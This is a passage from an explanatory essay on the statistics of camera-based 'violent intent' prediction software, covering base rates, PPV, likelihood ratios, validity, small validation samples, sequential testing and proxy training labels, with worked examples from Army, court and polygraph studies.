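# Base rates and validity problems in machine prediction of violent intent

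## What it means to predict violent intent

Machine prediction of violent intent attempts to identify, from recordings of a person's face, body or movements, when that person is about to hurt someone. Companies sell such systems to security staff at campuses, large venues and other public places, promising to alert an operator before an assault starts. People tried to judge dangerousness from appearance long before this software existed. In the nineteenth century, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso taught that "born criminals" had telltale features such as asymmetrical faces and abnormal earlobes. *Minority report*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of predicting violence, notes that his theory is now considered pseudoscience. Current products instead analyze how a person's face and body move.

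Emotivae is an American company founded in 2025, according to its profile on a security trade site (SecurityInfoWatch, *emotivae inc*). In an August 2026 product entry, SecurityInfoWatch's *Micro-expression analysis for aggression detection*, the company describes software that watches live or recorded video for micro-expressions (very brief movements of the face), blink rate, pupil size, posture and gesture. The company concedes that any one of these signals is noise, but says that several converging over time become a prediction. It gives particular weight to a mismatch between the face a person tries to show and the feeling underneath, which it calls "the point where intent becomes visible". It says it validated an accuracy of over 90% on public datasets of facial expressions, emotions and actions, but does not mention a test on assaults. Writing for Ambient.ai, a competing security company,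 Barra (2026) says in *AI Workplace Violence Prevention* that video analysis can pick up "precursor behaviors" before violence escalates.

### From intention to alert

For a claim like Emotivae's to be true, several steps have to work in sequence. Suppose a man on a station platform has decided to hit a stranger. A camera can't record the decision itself, so the decision has to change his behaviour, perhaps by making him clench his fists, pace or stare. The camera has to record that change clearly enough for software to turn it into a measured cue, such as the angle of an arm or the tension of a facial muscle. A model then combines the cues into a score, and the system sends an alert if the score passes a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. Finally, a guard looks at the screen and either walks over or dismisses the alert.

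Prediction can fail at any step between a person's intention and a guard's response. Someone planning violence may deliberately keep a still face. *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts* (Davis, Perry and colleagues, 2013), a RAND review, calls such countermeasures "a big problem" that much of the literature passes over. A pillar may also block the camera's view, or the guard may have stopped looking at alerts. Failures near the start are the worst because later steps can't correct them. If an intention never changed the person's behaviour, a better camera or model won't detect it.

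Another difficulty is that the man's intention causes his pacing, but the software has to infer the intention from the pacing, and people pace for many reasons. The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem when it designed a complete system of this kind in the 2000s. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008) describes a silent video camera that would film travellers while a screener questioned them, a computer that would pick out behaviour associated with deception or hostile intent, and an indicator that would discreetly alert the screener. The department kept the list of behaviours secret, but said that a traveller who was too hot, or late for a flight, could show similar ones.

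Its remedy was to have the alert only prompt the screener to ask more questions, and the answers would help to separate deception from the effects of a stuffy room. This is a fair defence of an imperfect system, and it recurs in arguments about such tools. An alert that leads to two more questions can acceptably be wrong much more often than one that sends a guard to restrain somebody. But the defence only works if the person who receives the alert checks it and has some means of doing so. The airport screener could talk to the traveller, whereas a control-room operator looking at the same pictures the software scored may have little to add.

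### Four tasks that go by one name

"Predicting violence" can mean at least four different tasks, and evidence that a system can do one of them is weak evidence that it can do the others.

The simplest task is detection, which means recognising violence that is already visible. icetana AI says its *Aggressive Behaviour Detection Software* finds fights and assaults "as they unfold", so that staff can still step in. Detection doesn't require inferring what anyone intended.

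Anticipating violence means using only information from before the attack. In *Preventing It Before It Happens*, Stefano Bargagni, who runs the emotion-analysis company MorphCast, computes a "danger score" for a clip of a man headbutting an Italian television journalist. The score is based on the anger, arousal and other emotions that his software assigns to the face, and it crosses his alert line about 1.9 seconds before the assault. He built the score afterwards, for one clip whose ending he knew, so the exercise shows what a warning would look like but not how often such warnings would be right.

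Forensic psychologists instead estimate a person's risk of violence over months or years. They have followed large numbers of convicted people, noted who offended again, and turned the characteristics associated with reoffending into checklists. According to In-Mind, practitioners use the results mainly to decide how intensively to treat someone and which problems to address. The estimate does not predict whether someone will be violent on a particular day, and even a man at high risk is peaceful on most days. A first-time attacker may also have had no record to assess.

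Inferring intent means making a claim about a person's mind. That claim can be true even if no violence follows, which makes it much harder to check than the other three. European law makes a similar distinction. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* applies its term to software that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, but not to software that merely detects an obvious expression or gesture. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. A system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent also counts as emotion recognition.

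Emotivae's description combines two of these jobs, since it promises an alert before the event and also says that intent becomes visible. A model might learn that two men who square up to each other outside a bar usually end up fighting, and warn of the fight fairly reliably without access to what either man intends. A vendor can test a claim to predict fights by checking the warnings against the fights that occur, but needs a further argument to claim that the system detects intent. The time scale also matters. Davis and colleagues point out that useful information about an attack may come from the moments before it or from observations months or years earlier, and a camera on a platform records only the moments before.

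### Violence, aggression, anger and intent

Even specialists don't always keep these four words distinct. *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression*, a medical review, criticizes psychologists and psychiatrists for using aggression, anger and hostility loosely and interchangeably. Still, the words have fairly standard meanings.

Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a psychology teaching text, gives the majority definition of aggression as any behaviour intended to harm someone who does not want to be harmed. Aggression must be observable, so angry thoughts alone do not count. Violence is aggression intended to cause extreme physical harm, such as injury or death. Anger is an emotion that moves people to act, and *Anger, Aggression, and Violence*, an article from the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA), stresses that the action may be constructive, as when reformers turned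 their anger into peaceful protest.

Intent is the hardest term to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A man may plan on Monday to stab a neighbour on Friday, reach into his bag on Friday to take out the knife, and then stab the neighbour on purpose. Only the stabbing is violence already under way. An observer could see him reach into the bag without knowing why, and Monday's plan may involve no movement at all. Intent to harm also differs from knowingly causing pain. Noba's example is a dentist who gives a painful injection in order to help.

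Some invented cases show how far the four can separate.

| Case | Anger | Intent to harm | Aggression | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer loses his temper at a till, says nothing and walks away | Yes | No | No | No |
| A man waits calmly outside a house and stabs the owner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two friends shove each other and laugh | No | No | No | No |
| A fan screams insults at a referee in order to humiliate him | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
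| A woman sets out to stab a rival, loses her nerve and goes home | Perhaps | Yes, for a while | No | No |

Systems that predict violence by reading emotion have difficulty with calm attackers. ISRA describes one of the two Columbine school shooters, who had been through anger management and wrote approvingly of it, then "coldly and meticulously" planned the killings with his classmate. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a review of treatment trials, separates proactive aggression, which a person plans in pursuit of a goal, from reactive aggression, which follows a provocation. Software that looks for rising anger can at best detect reactive aggression.

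In reactive violence, intent may not yet exist when a system would need to detect it. When a quarrel turns into a fight, a person may decide to strike only as they raise their arm. Ten seconds earlier, they would be visibly angry but would not yet intend to strike. An alert at that point could turn out correct, but it would have predicted the punch without detecting an intention to throw it.

When two friends shove each other in play, their movements may look much like an assault, but they are harmless because of what the friends understand about each other. Robbery also complicates definitions of violent intent. One proposal in *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression* allows for "instrumental" aggression, in which harm results though anger and even the wish to harm may be absent, as when a thief knocks someone over to get a phone.

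Some definitions of violence include more than physical harm. *Self- and Other-Directed Aggressive Behavior and Safety Measures*, a study of a psychiatric ward, cites the World Health Organization's definition, which covers threats and the use of power and counts psychological harm and deprivation among the results. A hospital that logs every shouted threat as violence will record far more violence than one that logs only physical attacks, and the same software would appear to perform quite differently when tested against each hospital's records.

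### Counting right and wrong alerts

Once violence is clearly defined, one can compare alerts with what happened. For example, a security firm might run its software on 1,000 short video clips, of which 100 stop just before a fight and the rest are followed by no violence.

| | Violence followed | No violence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
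| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 80 are true positives and the 90 are false positives, or false alarms. The 20 are false negatives, the cases the software missed, and the 810 are true negatives. Nearly every figure researchers and vendors quote is calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which violence followed | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
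| Sensitivity | Share of violent cases that the system flagged | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the system flagged | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Specificity | One minus the false-positive rate | 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases that were violent | 80 of 170, or about 47% |
| Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate | 80% ÷ 10% = 8 |

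Sensitivity, the share of violent cases that set off an alert, is easy to confuse with PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. PPV is what matters to a guard who has just received an alert. The likelihood ratio, which is 8 in this example, links the two. Before any alert, the odds of violence are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and an alert multiplies them by 8, giving odds of 8 to 9. By Bayes' rule, PPV falls as violence becomes rarer, even if the software stays the same.

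Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system got right. It is the figure vendors like best and probably the least useful one here. In the example, the system got 890 of 1,000 cases right, or 89%. Software that never raised an alert would get 900 right, or 90%. A claim of "over 90% accuracy" therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many cases were violent and how many of the errors were false alarms rather than missed cases.

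All these figures apart from the base rate depend on the threshold. Emotivae tells customers that adjustable thresholds give them "full control over false-positive rates". This is true in the sense that a high enough threshold stops all false alarms, but it also stops the correct ones. Davis and colleagues call the trade-off between misses and false alarms a major challenge for detection systems. Researchers often use the AUC to compare systems without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random violent case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

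A system's scores can rank cases well without being probabilities. To be read as probabilities, the scores must be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of violence end in violence. Bargagni sets his alert line at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but he made the scale by combining measures of emotion, which gives no reason to read 0.7 as a 70% chance of an assault.

The table is harder to fill in outside an exercise with clips. Somebody has to choose whether a "case" is a person, a clip or a three-second window of video. An hour of video from one camera contains 1,200 such windows, so a false-positive rate per window is very different from a rate per person. Successful interventions can also be recorded as errors. If a guard responds to an alert and talks to an angry man, who then goes home, the alert counts as false because no violence followed. Defenders of these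 systems can reasonably say that some false alarms are prevented assaults, but the table alone cannot distinguish those from the other false alarms to which a guard responded.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure, in this case the intent to harm. A score built from anger and stress might track agitation very well and still lack construct validity as a measure of intent.

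Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with an independently recorded outcome. For a prediction of violence, the natural criterion is whether an assault followed. The Department of Homeland Security planned to compare its computer's output with the results of screening interviews, which are easier to obtain than records of attacks but are a less direct measure of violence.

External validation means testing a finished model on data from another place, time or population. Project Hostile Intent illustrates the need for it. After laboratory tests at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2006 and 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security wanted to try the technology on real airport passengers, partly to learn whether the behaviours seen in the laboratory looked different in airports.

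A system can have one kind of validity and lack the others. For example, a model might forecast fights in a particular bar from the crowding at closing time. Its scores would agree with the bar's record of fights, so it would have criterion validity there. But it would not measure anyone's intentions, and it would probably be useless in a hospital waiting room.

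## Why rare violence produces mostly false alarms

Most of a system's alerts could be false even if it measured what its makers claim, matched the record of assaults and kept working in new places. Almost anywhere that someone might install such a system, harmless people vastly outnumber those about to attack, so flagging a small percentage of the harmless people can easily produce more alerts than flagging a large percentage of the attackers.

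### A million passers-by

Suppose a station operator buys software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are hypothetical and generous. A million people pass the cameras, and 10 of them are about to attack someone. The software flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Roughly 1 in 1,100 alerts is for an attacker.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of numbers. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and q for the false-positive rate:

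PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all passers-by who are both violent and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are harmless and flagged. In the station, about 0.09% of flagged passers-by are violent (0.000009 divided by 0.0100089).

The rule is easier to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Before the alert, the odds that a given passer-by is an attacker are 10 to 999,990, or 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. After the alert, the odds are 90 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,111. The alert is quite informative, but the initial odds are so low that the flagged person is still almost certainly harmless.

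Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the software caught all 10 attackers, the likelihood ratio would rise from 90 to 100 and the 10,000 false alerts would remain. Halving the false-positive rate would double the likelihood ratio.

Both supporters and critics of such software accept this calculation. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) defends a neural network that classified Chinese men as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. Journalists had focused on its 89% sensitivity, but the paper uses Bayes' rule to show that a flagged man would have only about a 4.4% chance of breaking the law, given the classifier's reported false-positive rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%. The correction is fair, but it also means that anyone who used the classifier to look for criminals would be wrong about roughly 22 of every 23 men it flagged, even if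 its published error rates held up.

### How low the false-positive rate would have to be

For half the alerts in the station to be true, the software could raise only 9 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million among the 999,990 harmless people, some 1,100 times lower than the 1% assumed above. If an operator accepted one true alert in ten, the rate could be as high as about 81 in a million.

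Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the requirement in general form. To reach a PPV of at least α, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least

α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

When α is one half, the first fraction equals 1, so the requirement equals the odds against violence. The first three likelihood ratios below are Pollanen's, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for half the alerts to be true | Highest false-positive rate allowed at 90% sensitivity |
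|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 3% | 32 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% (the station) | 99,999 | 0.0009% |

Pollanen examines the questionnaires and point scores that American courts use before trial to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent felony if released. Between 2% and 5% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony, usually measured over 6 to 24 months. Current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. In records of 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the "high risk" label of a tool called COMPAS had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for violent reoffending, and 47% of the people it labelled reoffended. But 17.3% of all the defendants reoffended under the broad definition of violence used in those records. At a base rate of 3%, the same label would be right about 12% of the time.

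These tools use criminal records to make predictions months ahead, so their likelihood ratios don't show how well a camera-based system would perform. But the formula applies to any flag, whether it comes from a neural network or a guard's hunch.

A vendor can't reach the required figure through recalibration, which rescales scores to match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged, because the same people end up above it. Recalibration doesn't strengthen the alerts, but it can usefully make the scores reflect how weak they are.

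A more serious objection is that the base rate may be too low. If guards and police stop some attacks before they happen, the records understate how many people were about to attack. Pollanen answers this for the courts by doubling the base rate from 3% to 6%, which lowers the required likelihood ratio from 32 to about 16, still far above 6. For the station, suppose guards had averted nine attacks for every one on record, so that 100 people in the million were dangerous. The software would raise 90 true alerts and still about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right.

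A single false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Among people in the Broward County data who did not go on to reoffend violently, COMPAS wrongly flagged 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants. Pollanen attributes such gaps partly to policing, because people in heavily policed areas collect more arrests and other recorded "risk factors" whether or not they are dangerous. In an invented example where both groups have a base rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 62.4%, this difference in records alone lowers PPV from 64% in one group to 11% in the other. A camera system would have a similar problem if a cue such as trembling hands were common in a harmless group, like people with a neurological disorder.

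Rare events can still be predictable in principle. Chaiken, Chaiken and Rhodes (1994), in *Predicting Violent Behavior and Classifying Violent Offenders*, give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which affects well under 1% of people but can be predicted with complete accuracy by testing for one missing enzyme. Before anyone knew about the enzyme, predicting the disease looked hopeless. They argue that rarity limits only the usefulness of inaccurate predictions. Predicting violent intent therefore depends largely on whether any visible sign is present in nearly everyone about to attack and absent in nearly everyone else. Pacing and clenched fists don't meet that standard. John Hollywood, a RAND researcher, has said that forecasting specific crimes would take predictions about a thousand times more precise than today's, which is close to the gap in the station example.

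### What accuracy and AUC leave out

A vendor's headline figures can look excellent even when nearly all the alerts are false. The table shows the station software applied to groups with different rates of violence, with its sensitivity and false-positive rate held constant.

| Share of cases that are violent | Accuracy | Accuracy of never raising an alert | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 50% | 98.9% |
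| 10% | 98.1% | 90% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 99% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 99.0% | 99.999% | 0.09% |

Accuracy rises from row to row even as PPV falls sharply, because harmless cases make up a growing share of the total and the software gets 99% of them right. The top row corresponds to a laboratory test with equal numbers of violent and harmless clips, and the bottom row to a station.

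Psychologists have known about this for seventy years. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using base rates alone. They were extending a point Rosen had made about suicide and other infrequent events in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954). Meehl and Rosen complained that tests were hard to check against this standard because base rates were "virtually never reported". The station software fails their criterion badly, as the bottom row of the table shows. However, the criterion treats a missed stabbing and a needless alert as equal errors, which few security managers would accept. The last part of this section discusses weighting the two errors differently.

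The AUC misleads in a different way, because it depends only on how the scores of violent cases compare with those of harmless ones and so stays the same whether violence is common or rare. It also gives almost no weight to the very low false-alarm rates that matter here. Suppose the scores of attackers and harmless people form two bell curves of equal width. The station software would then have an AUC of about 0.995, which most researchers would consider superb. Software with the same 90% sensitivity but only 9 false alarms per million would have an AUC of about 0.99996. The station software would raise about 1,100 times as many false alerts, although the two AUCs differ by only about 0.005.

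The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows what an AUC can mean in practice. The US Department of Energy was using polygraphs (lie detectors that record heart rate and similar bodily responses) to screen its laboratory staff for spies. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with an "accuracy index" of 0.90, and worked out the results at two cut-offs. The index is the same kind of measure as the AUC, and the council thought 0.90 was higher than polygraph screening could achieve.

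| Cut-off | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84.0% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

Both rows share one index. The stricter cut-off raises the likelihood ratio from 5 to about 51, so moving a threshold, unlike recalibrating, makes each alert more trustworthy. But 8 of the 10 spies then pass. The stricter test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, yet about 19 of every 20 people it flags are loyal. The council concluded that both options were unacceptable. It also warned that believing the polygraph to be accurate could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

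A precision-recall curve makes the problem visible. For each threshold, it shows the share of violent cases the system catches (recall, or sensitivity) and the share of its alerts that are true (precision, or PPV). The station software would appear on it with a recall of 90% and a precision of 0.09%. A system that flagged people at random would have a precision equal to the base rate, here 0.001%, so the curve also shows that the software does far better than chance even though nearly all its alerts are false.

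Precision depends on the mix of cases in the test. On a set of clips that are half violent, the same software has a precision of 98.9%. A precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor has computed it at the base rate of the place where the system will run. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and false-positive rate can do that with Bayes' rule. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that sensitivity and specificity "do not inform clinical decisions", since they describe how likely a test result is for a patient whose condition is already known, while a doctor needs to know how likely the condition is given the result. This seems too strong, because although the two figures are useless alone, a doctor can combine them with a base rate to calculate that probability.

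### How many harmless people a test needs

A required false-positive rate as low as 9 in a million is hard to verify. If a vendor runs the software on n harmless people and it raises no false alarms, that does not prove the rate is zero, because a system with a low false-positive rate can easily raise none in a small test.

The chance of no false alarm in n independent cases is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually ask for the largest q at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

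(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no false alarms in n harmless cases, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 3/n.

A perfect result on 900 harmless clips is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.33%, or about 3,300 false alerts per million passers-by. To show a rate below 9 in a million, a tester would have to run the software on about 333,000 harmless people without a single false alert. If there were one false alert, the test would need about 527,000 people.

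The cases also have to be independent, and neighbouring windows of video are not, because they show the same people in the same light. Cut into three-second windows, 278 hours from one camera would yield more than 333,000 cases, so a vendor could appear to meet the standard in twelve days. If the camera filmed a quiet corridor, the footage would also provide little evidence of how the system would perform on a crowded platform.

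Research samples in this field can be far smaller than that. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, includes one that used brain blood flow and clinical risk factors to predict reoffending in 44 forensic patients. Even if all 44 had been harmless and the model had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be about 7%. That rate may be tolerable in a group where reoffending is common, but it would be far too high in a station, where very few people are violent.

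The false-positive rate is much easier to measure in real use than sensitivity. Almost everyone who passes through a busy station is harmless, so almost every alert is false, and the share of passers-by who trigger one is very close to the false-positive rate. A vendor with a live installation has no good excuse for not reporting it. But a million passers-by yield only 10 attacks, which is too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Even if the software caught all 10, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%.

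### A million soldiers

*Predicting non-familial major physical violent crime perpetration in the US Army* (Rosellini, Monahan and colleagues, 2015) used the records of all 975,057 soldiers who served between 2004 and 2009. Of these, 5,771 committed a first major violent crime outside the family, such as murder, robbery or aggravated assault. Several machine-learning models, trained on records that predated the crimes, predicted them with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.82. The main predictors were social disadvantage, being early in a military career, previous crime and treatment for mental disorder. The 5% of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for about a third of the crimes.

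*Predicting Violent Behavior*, a paper by Berntson on the National Academies' website, converts these percentages into numbers of people. Subtraction gives the number of harmless soldiers outside the top 5% and the total number of harmless soldiers.

| | Violent crime | No violent crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by predicted risk | 2,020 | 46,732 | 48,752 |
| Everyone else | 3,751 | 922,554 | 926,305 |
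| Total | 5,771 | 969,286 | 975,057 |

The model caught 35% of the offenders, and 4.1% of the soldiers it flagged were offenders.

Berntson mistakenly calls the remaining 96% the "false alarm rate". It is the share of alerts that were wrong, calculated by dividing the 46,732 harmless soldiers who were flagged by everyone who was flagged. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate, and it always equals one minus PPV. "False alarm rate" normally means the false-positive rate, which divides the same 46,732 by all 969,286 harmless soldiers and comes to 4.8%. A model that flagged 96% of harmless soldiers and only 35% of offenders would be much worse than guessing, whereas this model's likelihood ratio was about 7.

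The opposite confusion helps vendors more. A reader may take a false-positive rate of 4.8% to mean that about one alert in twenty is wrong, when 23 in 24 are. Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues making a similar mistake, treating the share of patients who show a sign as the share of people with the sign who are patients. In the later study *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, participants who were trying to be accurate still treated the two probabilities as equal, even when the base rates they had supplied themselves implied that they could not be.

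Rosellini and colleagues then tested the model on a separate sample from 2011 to 2013. By Berntson's count, this sample contained 43,248 soldiers, of whom only 16 committed a violent crime, and 8 of the 16 were among the 2,162 soldiers in the top 5%. Sensitivity rose to 50% and the likelihood ratio to about 10, so the model appeared to separate offenders from others better than before. But PPV fell from 4.1% to 0.4% because the base rate dropped about sixteenfold, from 0.59% to 0.037%, which outweighed the improvement in the likelihood ratio. The base rate may have dropped partly because the period was shorter.

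Sixteen offenders are also too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely, since 8 out of 16 is compatible with anything from about 25% to 75%. The original study gives the share of crimes in the top 5% as 50.5%, which no whole number out of 16 can produce, so the researchers probably weighted the sample and Berntson's eight is an approximation.

The model's usefulness depends on what the Army does with it. A Defense Science Board task force, set up after an Army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, found "no effective formula" for predicting violent behaviour. Berntson, who served on the task force, thinks such models may help to set policy for groups but cannot pick out individuals. *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior* (Bokhari, 2023) similarly concludes that neither clinicians nor statistical tools are accurate enough for routine use. Rosellini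 and colleagues had preventive programmes in mind, and said that any decision would have to weigh the programmes' effect against their cost. That seems right, since offering counselling to the 48,752 soldiers would reach a third of future offenders, while discharging them would punish 23 harmless soldiers for every violent one.

### Watching only high-risk places

Defenders of these systems can reply that a hospital could point the cameras at a psychiatric ward, or a city at a street where fights break out every weekend, instead of watching a million commuters. The reply is arithmetically sound, because with a likelihood ratio of 90, half the alerts are true once the base rate reaches 1 in 91.

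Few groups are that dangerous over the short periods that matter to a guard. Even in groups with a known high risk over months, most flags can be false. Defendants awaiting trial have already been arrested, yet Pollanen puts the PPV of a violence flag among them at 8% to 17%. Research on suicide among soldiers shows that false alarms can still predominate in a group selected for much higher risk. According to *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)*, soldiers who had just left a psychiatric hospital died by suicide at a yearly rate of 264 per 100,000, against 18.5 in the Army as a whole. Researchers then used machine learning to find the riskiest 5% of hospital stays, which preceded more than half of these deaths. The yearly rate in that group was 3,824 per 100,000, about 200 times the Army's, but roughly 96 out of 100 people in it would not die by suicide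 in a year.

The software may also be less accurate in high-risk places. Its 1% false-positive rate might hold for commuters, but harmless people in an emergency waiting room are often in pain, frightened or angry. If the software flags 10% of them, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9. At a base rate of 1 in 91, PPV then drops from 50% to 9%. So a vendor can't calculate PPV by combining an error rate from one place with a base rate from another. Using the software only in high-risk places also misses attacks elsewhere, which matters most to buyers who want to stop a rare attack in an unexpected place.

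### Adding a second test

Medicine handles rare diseases by testing in stages, and security could do the same. Suppose everyone flagged by the station software takes a second test, and everyone flagged again takes a third, each with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate. If the tests make their errors independently, only one in a million people without violent intent would be flagged by all three, along with about 73% of those who have it.

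| Tests failed in a row | Attackers still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

If tests make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two tests with a ratio of 90 each have a combined ratio of 8,100, and three have 729,000. Combining tests is the defenders' best answer to the base-rate problem, and it would work if the tests' errors were independent.

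But the second test screens only people who failed the first, so the relevant false-positive rate is the one among those people, who are not typical. A second system that also analyses movement will probably flag a man whom the first flagged because he was late, sweating and pacing. If the second test wrongly flags half of the 10,000 harmless people instead of 1%, about 5,000 remain alongside the 8 attackers, and PPV is still only 0.16%. Adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping. If one harmless person in 1,000 is in a state that triggers every behavioural test, any chain of such tests will produce at least 1,000 false alerts per million people, and PPV can never exceed 1%.

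The same problem affects a single system that combines many cues. Emotivae's argument, that each signal is noise but several together make a prediction, requires the cues to be at least partly independent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a minimum number of suspicious attributes. As the minimum rises, false positives fall very quickly, but eventually the true targets stop matching too, and the gain in PPV slows. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless passers-by show one suspicious cue on average, attackers show four, and the cues occur independently. Requiring five cues leaves about 3,700 harmless people in the million and 4 of the 10 attackers. Requiring eight leaves about 10 harmless people but catches only one attacker in twenty. Both results would be worse if the cues rose together, as sweating and fidgeting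 do on a hot platform.

A useful second test therefore has to draw on different evidence. A weapons scan might qualify, since being late for a train doesn't make someone more likely to carry a knife, though it would miss an unarmed attacker. The Department of Homeland Security's planned questioning of flagged travellers is another attempt at such a test. Having a guard watch the same video again is a poor second test. The National Research Council observed that doctors who screen for rare conditions usually have a more accurate follow-up test, but that the polygraph has none, so a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine different kinds of screening, but in 2003 it found no serious research on how to do so. An investigation of a suspected spy can take months, but a warning that comes two seconds before a punch leaves no time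 for a second test.

### When a miss would be a catastrophe

The remaining reply is that the false alarms are acceptable. If an attack might kill several people and an alert only makes a guard look up, a thousand false alarms could be worth tolerating.

Decision theory gives this a precise form. Let C be the cost of responding to a harmless person, and B the harm that a response prevents, on average, when the person really is an attacker. If p is the probability of an attack, responding is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, the threshold is

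p > C / (C + B)

If ignoring an attacker and bothering a harmless person do equal harm, responding makes sense only if the probability of an attack is above 50%. If ignoring an attacker does 10,000 times as much harm, the probability only has to be above about 1 in 10,000. After an alert in the station, the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,111, so responding makes sense if ignoring an attacker does more than 1,111 times as much harm as bothering a harmless person.

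If a guard checks each alert with a 30-second glance, 1,111 false alerts take a little over nine hours, and many people would pay for nine hours of work to stop one stabbing. The base-rate argument alone therefore does not show that such a system is worthless.

However, B must count only the harm that the response prevents. If a glance stops only one attack in ten, an attack must be more than 11,000 times as bad as the interruption to justify the glance. B also shrinks as false alarms accumulate, because a guard who has just dismissed a thousand alerts will look less carefully at the next one. C includes the harm to the person flagged, and it grows quickly with the severity of the response. The grounds for glancing at 1,111 harmless people per attacker would not justify searching or restraining them. For jailing a defendant before trial, Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by Megan Stevenson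 and Sandra Mayson that puts the required probability well above 50%.

The severity of an attack can also justify responding to people the software has not flagged, each of whom still has about 1 chance in 990,000 of being an attacker. If missing an attack is more than 990,000 times as bad as the response, the guards should respond to everybody, as airports do when they scan every passenger's luggage, and the software is unnecessary. If it is less than 1,111 times as bad, they should ignore the alerts. The alerts can improve a decision only when the ratio lies between those two numbers. An operator who wants to justify the system by the severity of attacks would have to say what the guards will do, how often that stops an attack and how much it harms everyone else.

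## What the training labels stand for

The calculations so far assume that somebody knows which people were about to attack. In practice, a developer has to label each training or test example as violent or harmless, and no archive records what people intended. The developer therefore uses a proxy label, a recorded stand-in for intent such as an arrest or an annotator's rating. The software learns to predict the proxy. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate measure how well its predictions match the proxy, so they show how well it predicts violent intent only to the extent that the proxy matches intent.

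### Six substitutes for intent

The simplest way to get footage of violence is to stage it. Transport for London (TfL) tested camera software at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, staff spent many days acting out the behaviour they wanted the software to recognise, and a police officer posed with a machete and a handgun. Staging is safe, and the developer knows exactly when each "attack" begins. But aggression requires an intention to harm, so a staged punch is not aggression, and its label records what the person directing the scene thinks an attack looks like. Many collections of facial expressions have the same weakness because the people in them were posing.

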